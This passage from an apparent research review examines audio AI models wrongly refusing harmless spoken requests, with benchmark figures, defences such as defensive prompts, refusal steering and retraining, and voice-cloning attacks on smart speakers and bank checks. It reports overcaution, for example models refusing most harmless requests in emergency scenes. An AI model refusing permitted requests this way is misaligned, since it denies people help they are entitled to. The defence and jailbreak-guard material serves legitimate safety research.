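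A speech synthesiser read out ten requests per scene, giving 500 recordings. Varying the speaker's sex, emotion and speed increased the total to 3,000. Three people checked 50 of the recordings. By majority vote, they judged that 92% of the requests sounded harmful alone and 95.3% were harmless with the background.

The main test covered 12 models from six families. On average, they refused 37% of the 500 harmless recordings. The table shows seven of the models, with speech-only refusal rates calculated from the published scores.

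| Model | Refused without background | Refused with harmless background | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82.6% | 66.2% | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.8% | 48.8% | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.6% | 43.8% | 55.9 |
| GPT-Audio | 41.6% | 42.8% | 48.2 |
| Kimi-Audio | 90.4% | 30.0% | 78.9 |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 26.0% | 20.2% | 39.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.4% | 17.8% | 82.8 |

Overall, GPT-Audio refused about as often with the background as without it, even though the background should have made the words harmless. It refused 59% of the requests in emergency scenes, where a refusal could do real harm. GPT-Audio-Mini refused far fewer harmless requests, but mainly because it refused few requests of any kind.

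Qwen2-Audio seems to use the background best, although it is one of the older models. But the background could also have drowned out some of the alarming words, and a model that missed them would have been less likely to refuse. The developers used a speech recogniser to check that the synthetic speech was clear, but only before they added the background. Scoring whether replies addressed the request, as well as whether they refused it, would help separate the two explanations.

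Differences between scene types are less reliable. Kimi-Audio refused 63.6% of the farming requests and 2.5% of the cooking requests, but the cooking figure is based on only 40 requests from four scenes.

When the developers added a written description of the background, the average refusal rate fell for every model. This suggests that the models had either failed to interpret the sound or not used it in deciding whether to answer. Telling a model to describe the background and work out the speaker's intention before answering also reduced refusals, from 43% to 18% for GPT-Audio and from 31% to 5% for Gemini 3, though Gemini 3 started from a lower rate than in the main test. The results do not show whether this instruction also led the models to answer more harmful requests.

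*AOR-Bench* has no purely written version of its requests, so it can't show whether people who speak get more refusals than people who type. Lin and colleagues' experiments come closer to that comparison. The text model Qwen2 had a balanced refusal rate of 88.0% on their written pairs, while Qwen2-Audio had 70.2% on the spoken ones. But a model with a balanced rate of 88% could refuse anywhere from 0% to 24% of harmless requests. Qwen2-Audio refused 21.6% of them, so Qwen2 may have refused at least as many.

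### Why defensive prompts look free

The easiest way to make a model more cautious is to add a written instruction telling it to check for harmful content and refuse if it finds any. Lin and colleagues adapted two such prompts, AdaShield and FSD, from models that process images. They tested both on Qwen2-Audio, using their paired requests and AirBench, a set of general questions about speech, sounds and music.

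| Prompt | Harmful refused | Paired harmless refused | General questions refused | Quality of general answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 21.6% | 1.2% | 7.43 |
| AdaShield | 75.6% | 36.0% | 2.8% | 7.39 |
| FSD | 90.0% | 63.6% | 2.6% | 7.31 |

FSD tripled the share of harmless requests refused in the paired set, but the last two columns show almost no harm from the prompts. Lin and colleagues explain that general questions are far from the boundary between acceptable and harmful, so making the model more cautious rarely affects them. A harmless question that shares most of its words with a harmful one is close to that boundary, much as a hoarse owner's score is close to the threshold of a speaker check.

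Even a small increase in the refusal rate for general questions causes many refusals when most requests are general. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, 500 are harmless but borderline, and the rest are general questions. At the rates in the table, FSD would block 28 more harmful requests and refuse about 340 more harmless ones, including roughly 130 general questions.

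The problem also affects models other than Qwen2-Audio. In *AOR-Bench*, a standing instruction that emphasised safety generally raised refusals, in some cases to 100%. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 harmless requests on ten openly available models. On average, the models refused 17.1% of the requests without a defence, 30.7% with a guard (a separate classifier that screens the audio before the model receives it) and 46.1% with a defensive prompt.

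The guard added little delay. It took 0.14 seconds per request, and on requests that all ten models answered, the total time rose from 6.3 to 6.6 seconds, including the time to score the reply. With the defensive prompt, the total was 4.5 seconds, mainly because the answers were shorter, but all ten models answered only two of the 200 harmful and harmless requests, so the figure is based on those two. Without a defence, all ten had answered 23. Feng and colleagues point out that a shorter wait may only mean that the system gave a brief refusal or blocked the request early.

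### Steering the model towards refusal

SARSteer, the method Lin and colleagues' paper is named after, changes the model's internal activity while it processes a request. Each layer of a language model represents the input so far as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. If refusals tend to lie in one direction from that point, moving the point for every request slightly that way should make the model refuse more often. The difficulty is moving the points for harmful requests without also moving those for harmless ones.

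To find the refusal direction, v, Lin and colleagues ran 100 harmful spoken requests through the model twice, once unchanged and once with the written sentence "I cannot assist with that" added. They then subtracted the model's average activity in the first run from its average activity in the second. They used written text because directions calculated from the audio alone did not work. On Qwen2-Audio, those directions raised the share of harmful requests answered from 51.6% to at least 84%.

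Some of v may also affect harmless requests. The researchers therefore ran 100 harmless requests and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the ten directions in which their activity varied most. They removed the part of v that lay along those directions:

adjusted direction = v − UUᵀv,

where the columns of U are the ten directions. In two dimensions, if v is (3, 4) and harmless requests vary mostly along the first axis, the adjusted direction is (0, 4). During use, the system adds a tenth of the adjusted direction to the model's activity at every layer, whatever the request. Without the adjustment, the method blocked harmful requests about as well but had a lower balanced refusal rate.

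SARSteer raised that rate on the paired requests from 70.2% to 80.0% for Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% for Kimi-Audio. The share of harmful requests answered fell from 51.6% to 10.8% for Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 10.0% for Kimi-Audio. Answers to general questions stayed about as good as before.

For three newer models, Lin and colleagues also give the share of harmless requests refused.

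| Model and defence | Harmful answered | Harmless refused | Balanced refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, none | 42.0% | 0.0% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, AdaShield | 25.2% | 54.4% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SARSteer | 31.2% | 0.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni, none | 7.2% | 1.0% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni, AdaShield | 3.6% | 55.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni, SARSteer | 5.2% | 1.6% | 94.0% |
| Voxtral-Mini, none | 34.0% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
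| Voxtral-Mini, AdaShield | 2.4% | 54.0% | 66.4% |
| Voxtral-Mini, SARSteer | 30.0% | 0.8% | 69.2% |

SARSteer added less than one percentage point to refusals of harmless requests, while AdaShield added more than 50. But SARSteer also protected less, and Voxtral-Mini still answered 30% of harmful requests with it, compared with 2.4% under AdaShield. SARSteer's benefit varied a great deal between models, and the balanced rate fell slightly for Voxtral-Mini and Qwen3-Omni, so the paper's claim that the method performs consistently well on all the models is too generous.

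*AOR-Bench* reports steering three models in the opposite direction, to make them less inclined to refuse. The models refused fewer harmless requests but also fewer harmful ones, and the balanced score got worse. One reason may be that the steering direction still included the part that the two kinds of request might share.

### Retraining on matched questions

Yang and colleagues changed the models permanently by training them on 700 harmful questions and 700 harmless ones. Their method, Reshaping Representation Space (RRS), compares the model's activity on harmless questions with its activity on harmful ones that it has been told to refuse. Refusals usually begin with "I", as in "I'm sorry", so RRS keeps the differences that most increase the likelihood of "I". Training then moves the activity for harmful questions in the direction of those differences and the activity for harmless questions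 the opposite way, with a penalty for changing the model too much.

They compared it with simpler training that taught the model only which word to begin with. One version of this training used harmless questions unrelated to the harmful ones, and the other used the reworded questions described earlier.

| Training | Qwen2-Audio: harmful answered | Qwen2-Audio: harmless refused | Qwen2.5-Omni: harmful answered | Qwen2.5-Omni: harmless refused |
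|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| First word, unrelated questions | 1.9% | 16.6% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| First word, matched questions | 2.6% | 10.1% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| RRS | 5.9% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Training with matched questions reduced refusals of harmless questions by an average of 6.2 percentage points across these two models and the older Qwen-Audio, with little loss of protection except on Qwen-Audio. A model trained on unrelated questions can learn to refuse whenever alarming words appear, whereas a model trained on matched questions has to use the rest of the sentence. RRS reduced these refusals further, to only 0.9 points above the rate of the original models. Another training method, meant to make refusals harder to bypass, led Qwen-Audio to refuse 85.5% of harmless questions.

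Without the penalty for changing the model, RRS raised Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate on harmless requests to 9.1% instead of 2.1%, and gave hardly any extra protection.

These low rates depend partly on the test questions. Before any defence was added, Qwen2-Audio refused 1.3% of Yang and colleagues' harmless questions, 17.8% of those in *AOR-Bench* and 21.6% of Lin and colleagues' paired ones. The studies also identified refusals in different ways, but a defence that adds less than a percentage point to the refusal rate on an easy test might add much more on a hard one. When Lin and colleagues tried RRS on their own requests, it blocked no additional harmful requests and barely changed the balanced rate, but they trained it on far fewer examples than its developers had.

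### Refusal by topic and by manner of speaking

The refusal rates for harmless requests in these studies all come from synthetic speech, except those for the general questions in AirBench. Yang and colleagues used Google's US English voices, while Lin's and Feng's teams used other synthesisers. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such recordings may not represent spontaneous speech, natural accents or noisy surroundings. The background sounds in *AOR-Bench* supply context, and its developers did not separately test noise that only makes speech harder to understand. None of the studies tested disordered speech.

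*AOR-Bench* varied some aspects of the voice and found no consistent effect. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of requests in a male voice and 41.8% in a female one. It refused a neutral voice more often than a happy or fearful one, whereas Gemini 2.5 refused the neutral voice least often. Lin and colleagues included accented speech in a further test, but only for harmful requests, so their 50 accented recordings don't show whether people with accents are refused more often when they ask for something harmless.

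The benchmarks thus test whether models refuse harmless requests because of their topic, but largely not whether they refuse because of how a person speaks. Recognition errors could connect the two. If changing one to three words can make a harmful question harmless, misrecognising one word could make a harmless question seem harmful, and systems already misrecognise more words from speakers with less familiar accents.

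Models sometimes misunderstand real voices, which affects the results of these tests. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi et al., 2026) collected harmful and stereotyping requests from volunteers in five languages, including native and non-native speakers of English. It counts a reply as "safe by accident" if it is harmless only because the model misunderstood the request. This was true of 9.9% of replies from GPT-realtime-2, the safest of the eight models overall. *RedVox* did not test harmless requests, which a model could wrongly refuse after a similar misunderstanding.

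*VoxSafeBench* (2026) compared synthetic speech with recordings by three adults in tests of whether a speaker's sex, emotion or surroundings led models to make unfair choices. Models responded fairly 4.5% of the time with synthetic speech and 7.4% with the recordings. Synthetic speech was a reasonable guide to results with recorded speech in that case, but three speakers can't represent the range of accents and speech disorders among users.

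A direct test would have many people, including people who stutter and people with different accents, read the same harmless requests, then compare how often the model refuses each speaker. It would also need to record which words the model recognised. A model that recognises the words correctly and still refuses may need better training on borderline topics, while one that mistakes "prevent" for "manufacture" needs better speech recognition.

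## Evidence from products in use: smart speakers, bank phone lines and their fallbacks

Researchers can try many thresholds, but a product has to use one. Manufacturers and banks say little about the ones they choose, so most of the evidence comes from help pages, a few published figures and tests by outsiders.

### What manufacturers say about their settings

Kwak, Huh and colleagues (2019), in *Voice Presentation Attack Detection through Text-Converted Voice Command Analysis*, wrote that the speaker checks in voice assistants are set to refuse few owners, and so accept more impostors. They attributed this to the checks' accuracy in background noise, which they put at only about 80 to 90%, and said a strict threshold would make the assistants tiresome to use. Four of the five researchers worked for Samsung, whose Bixby assistant was one of their examples. However, they gave these claims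 as context for their study and did not measure any product's error rates.

Apple's 2018 figures don't clearly fit that description. Its system refused 5.2% of owners' attempts to wake the device and accepted 3.2% of other people's. The 5.2% includes attempts that the wake-word detector missed, so it overstates how strict the speaker check was. In the same test, an earlier version refused 9.8% of owners' attempts and accepted 11.9% of other people's, so a better model reduced both errors. Apple's later article, written for iOS 17, describes further improvements but gives no error rates.

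Google acknowledges on its help page that a speaker may wake when nobody has said "Hey Google" and may fail to wake when somebody has, particularly in a noisy room. Users can make the wake-word detector more or less sensitive, but the setting applies to everyone who uses the device. If one member of a household has a speech disorder and needs high sensitivity, the others will probably get more false activations.

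A user who fails Google's speaker check, Voice Match, loses less than one who can't wake the device. According to an older help page, Google treats an unrecognised speaker as a guest, who can still ask general questions but can't get the owner's personal results, such as calendar entries. Someone whose voice is similar to the owner's might also get those results, according to the same page.

Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* explains that an owner whom the device keeps failing to recognise can record her voice again. She can also turn Voice Match off and then restore personal results without it. But according to the older page, anyone can get those results if nobody has linked a voice to the device. The owners whom Voice Match most often fails to recognise may therefore end up with no voice check protecting their personal results.

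Amazon customers can restrict voice purchases to recognised household members, but the restriction doesn't cover digital purchases such as Kindle books, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. If an order fails, Amazon's *Can't Place Orders with Alexa* tells customers to check their payment method, purchase settings and security code, and whether their voice ID is enabled for orders. It doesn't mention that Alexa might have failed to recognise an enrolled voice, so a customer with a cold could check every setting and still not find the cause.

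### Why refusals are harder to count than false activations

Refusals are harder to measure than false activations because a device that wakes by mistake leaves a recording, while one that fails to wake usually doesn't. Apple says in *Hey Siri* that it estimated false activations and accepted impostors every week from samples of real use. To estimate refusals, it had to extrapolate from genuine calls that scored just above the threshold and from sounds that scored just below it on devices carried by its development staff. Those staff may not have included many people with speech disorders or unfamiliar accents, and neither sample would include calls that scored far below the threshold.

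Outsiders can measure false activations by playing speech that contains no wake word and watching whether the device responds. In 2020, Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers and found hundreds of phrases that falsely activated them. That same year, Dubois and colleagues played television programmes to smart speakers and observed as many as 0.95 false activations an hour.

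Apple reported only one false activation a month for its 2018 system. It tested 2,800 hours of podcasts and other audio, or nearly four months of continuous sound, so that rate represents about four false activations in all. The 2020 result differs partly because Apple's system checks who is speaking, while a shared smart speaker often has to respond to anyone in the room. Both results are now old, and they come from different devices and recordings.

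The commands that Kwak and colleagues analysed give a rough idea of how often requests failed after the assistant had woken. A large company logged about 48 million English commands from about 3 million US smartphone users in November and December 2017. The researchers removed entries that contained no words or that the assistant had not processed successfully, leaving 34.6 million commands from 2.6 million users.

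More than a quarter of the logged commands were therefore unusable, and roughly 400,000 people had no usable command in two months. Some presumably asked for something the assistant couldn't do or pressed a button by accident. Others may have spoken clearly but given up when the assistant didn't understand them. The published figures don't separate these groups, and today's assistants understand much more.

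### Three smart speakers and one owner's voice

In *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants* (2026), Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues tested an Apple HomePod Mini, an Amazon Echo Show 5 and a Google Home Mini in a quiet living room. They enrolled one person's voice on all three devices, then tried that voice, other people's voices, recordings and synthetic speech.

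Once a voice was enrolled, all three devices reserved sensitive requests for the owner. But they checked only the wake word, so after the owner had said one such as "Alexa", anyone else could finish the command. This spares the owner further checks, but an attacker has to imitate only a word or two. Apple's article on iOS 17 describes a second speaker check on the whole request for personal devices such as iPhones. The HomePod in this test ran older software, and the article does not specify whether the second check applies to shared speakers.

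To test how well the devices resisted cloned voices, the researchers made clones with four easily obtained tools. Alexa accepted all four clones, Google Home accepted three and the HomePod accepted one. When the researchers used that one to ask "who am I?", the HomePod replied "you sound like" followed by the owner's name, instead of its usual "you are". They took this as a sign that the match was less certain, although the HomePod still accepted the voice.

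The test was too small to show whether the stricter device also refused its owner more often, as might be expected. In one series of 50 attempts, the owner was recognised every time, which is compatible with an actual false rejection rate of up to about 6%. All the attempts came from one healthy person speaking from within a metre.

The count also leaves out the spoken commands, about one in ten, that did not reach the device properly, because the researchers repeated those trials. This was reasonable in a study of whether a device would authorise a voice once it had picked it up. But for someone trying to make a call, a missed command is as much of a failure as a refusal.

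### People who speak through a device

Esposito (2023) points out in *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* that many people who rely on a speech-generating device also use it to operate a smart speaker. He cites one study in which people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, used synthetic voices to send text messages through Siri or an Echo.

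A perfect spoof detector or liveness check would refuse every one of these commands. The false rejections discussed so far came from errors that better detection could reduce. Here, better detection makes the problem worse, because the voice is synthetic and the designer wrongly assumes that anyone using a synthetic voice is an attacker.

The HomePod may already reject synthetic speech. In the 2026 tests, it ignored a generic synthetic voice even when the voice only asked for music, while the other two devices played the music. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues infer that the HomePod detects synthetic speech and disregards it. But it also ignored normal recordings of its owner, so something may have been lost in playback. The researchers did not test a real speech-generating device, which might give a different result.

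If their inference is right, the HomePod refused a harmless request from an obviously synthetic voice but accepted sensitive ones after a convincing clone had said the wake word. A disabled user has no reason to hide that her voice is synthetic, but an attacker does, so a detector that catches only obviously synthetic voices may refuse more disabled users than skilled attackers.

Esposito proposes that users should be able to choose among four levels of tolerance for synthetic speech on their device. He treats what he calls self-issued commands separately. These are commands that a device plays through its own loudspeaker and then obeys, for example because an attacker has hidden them in a radio stream. He argues that a device can always refuse them because no legitimate user needs them.

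| Level | Self-issued commands | Other synthetic speech | Consequence for someone with a speech-generating device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | accepted | accepted | can use the device, with no protection |
| 1 | refused | accepted | can use the device, but so can any other synthetic voice |
| 2 | refused | accepted only from voices the device has learned | can use the device after a short training session |
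| 3 | refused | refused | cannot use the device by voice |

He recommends level 2 as the best compromise and level 1 for people who can't complete the training or who use several synthetic voices. Level 2 protects less than it appears to if the user's device has a standard voice, because an attacker can generate commands in that voice. A person who still has recordings of her own voice could have a unique synthetic copy made, but someone could record and clone that copy like any other voice.

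In 2023, Esposito found that most commercial devices were at level 0, that most research aimed at level 3, and that no existing product or method fully provided level 1 or 2. He built a detector for level 1 that uses the device's access to the audio it is playing, so it doesn't have to judge whether a voice is human. It is therefore a rare defence that blocks an attack without testing for any property that legitimate users might share.

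### Phone lines that use the voice as proof

Journalists have deceived voice checks on phone lines in several ways. In 2017, the BBC reported that a reporter's non-identical twin had got into the reporter's HSBC account by imitating his voice. The twin failed seven times before he succeeded, so he benefited from the same retries that help a hoarse customer. In 2023, a *Vice* journalist used a clone of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account, and a *Guardian* journalist did the same with Centrelink, the Australian government's welfare service.

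These demonstrations show that such attacks could work, but not how often they succeed or how many genuine customers the same checks refused. The institutions may also have improved their checks since. Wrongful refusals are much less newsworthy than break-ins, because the customer usually just goes through to an agent and answers some questions.

More recent claims are harder to verify. In TechTarget's *Deepfakes are killing biometric trust*, Gaurav Kulkarni of Microsoft says he got past a voice check in an authorised test using synthetic speech based on publicly available recordings. He doesn't name the system or say how many attempts he needed.

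Some people conclude that voice should no longer count as proof of identity. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushing pace on need for advanced deepfake detection tools* describes a paper by Hannah-Rose Shearman, a cybersecurity student, who argues that cheap cloning tools have undermined the assumption that a voice is unique to its owner. She expects fraud eventually to cost more than voice authentication is worth. NIST's rule against authenticating people by voice means that US federal agencies can't accept it as proof of identity.

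The alternative is to keep voice but combine it with other evidence, such as a trusted device or the customer's usual behaviour. The specialists whom TechTarget interviewed favour this approach, though several of them work for companies that sell security products or advice. Biometric Update also quotes a survey by DataVisor, a vendor of fraud-prevention software, in which 74% of senior fraud and money-laundering specialists called AI-driven fraud a top threat. The figure reflects the worries of DataVisor's customers and doesn't measure how many attacks succeed.

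The practical difference between the two positions depends on which impostors a bank expects. Suppose a voice check accepts 97% of account holders, 1% of strangers using their own voices and 80% of clones. A match is 97 times as likely from the account holder as from a stranger, but only about 1.2 times as likely from the account holder as from a clone. It therefore helps the bank rule out a thief who has found a bank card, but barely helps it rule out a fraudster with a cloning tool.

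A bank that accepts this reasoning could let callers hear their balance after a voice match but require another form of verification for a transfer. It would also have less reason to set a strict voice-match threshold, which does little to stop good clones. The quality of the bank's checks would then depend mostly on the other form of verification.

### Whom the fallbacks burden

The simplest way to reduce refusals is to check fewer commands. If a user gives 20 commands a day and a speaker check wrongly refuses 5% of them, she is refused about once a day. If the device checks only the one sensitive command among those 20, she is refused about once every 20 days. All three smart speakers in the 2026 study worked this way, except for the HomePod's response to synthetic speech.

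The benefit of requiring an unlock for sensitive commands depends on defining "sensitive" narrowly. In 2019, Bixby required users to unlock their phones before most useful commands, including calling someone and setting an alarm. Setting an alarm was the third most common request among people who used the assistant fewer than 20 times a month, so a rule meant for exceptional cases affected an everyday request.

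Kwak and colleagues proposed checking instead whether the wording of a command was unusual for that user. Their system had an equal error rate of about 3.4%. It should be less sensitive to hoarseness than a speaker check, as long as the recogniser gets the words right, but it may flag an owner who tries to pay by voice for the first time. The test also used genuine users' commands in place of real attacks. The researchers searched for commands that could do harm if an attacker gave them, and 69% of the resulting examples were about alarms.

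When a device does need further proof, each way of providing it excludes different people.

| Fallback | Works well for | Harder for |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the phrase | people refused because of a passing noise | people whose voice always scores low |
| Spoken code | people with a changed or synthetic voice | people whose speech the recogniser often mishears, or who are not alone |
| Confirmation on a phone | people who are hoarse or in a noisy room | people who can't see, hold or afford a suitable phone |
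| Human agent | people with unusual circumstances | people who can't wait, hear well or speak easily |

When an attempt at the wake word narrowly fails, Apple's detector lowers its cut-off score for a few seconds, so a second attempt is more likely to succeed even if the user speaks in exactly the same way. Because the period is so short, it adds few false activations. Users whose first attempt scores far too low don't get this help.

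A spoken code does not verify the speaker's voice. Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes an optional four-digit code. If a recogniser mishears one digit in 100, the code fails about 4% of the time. If the speaker's accent raises that to one digit in 20, the code fails about 19% of the time. Esposito notes that anyone within earshot can learn the code, and Kwak and colleagues add that frequent requests for a secret word interrupt the user.

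Confirmation on a phone avoids both problems. When the HomePod did not recognise the voice behind a request to send a message, it let the user authenticate with Face ID or a passcode on a nearby iPhone. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues point out that this helps an owner who is hoarse or in a noisy room. But confirming on a phone removes much of the convenience of a voice interface, and it doesn't help someone who uses one because she can't operate a phone.

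A human agent can handle cases that no designer foresaw, but should not try to judge by ear whether a caller is real. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues collected 890 judgements from website visitors who heard human and synthetic recordings. The visitors were right 57% of the time and mistook 43% of the human recordings for AI. An agent who trusted such impressions would turn away many genuine callers.

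Agents can ask questions instead, but attackers can prepare answers. Brian Behe of RIIG Technology, a security company, told TechTarget that many failures happen in account recovery and at help desks, where an attacker only has to persuade an employee. A bank that sends every doubtful call to poorly trained staff may lose the protection of its strict voice check. If the staff checks are equally strict, customers wrongly refused by the voice check may be refused again.

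Enrolment can be just as weak. Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues found that when an unrecognised person asked Alexa who was speaking, it offered to learn the new voice, and the person could then give commands. This makes it easy to add a guest or to enrol again after an illness, but it also lets a stranger in the room become a recognised user without any verification.

### How much failure people tolerate

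Little evidence exists on how many refusals people accept before they give up, and most of it is indirect. In the 2017 logs, about half of the users gave four or fewer commands a month. At Apple's 2018 refusal rate of 5.2%, someone who called the assistant four times a month would be refused about once in five months, while someone who called it 500 times a month would be refused 26 times a month. But frequent refusals may lead people to use an assistant less, so low use does not show that refusals are rare.

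A small field study by Esposito suggests that people tolerate a lot of poor performance from voice assistants. In three households, he ran a malicious program on an Echo that intercepted commands and answered in Alexa's place. Everyone noticed that the replies were slow and sometimes wrong, but only one person became suspicious and switched the device off. The others carried on as if this were an ordinary fault, and he recorded all 41 commands they gave. The participants knew Esposito, which may have made them more trusting.
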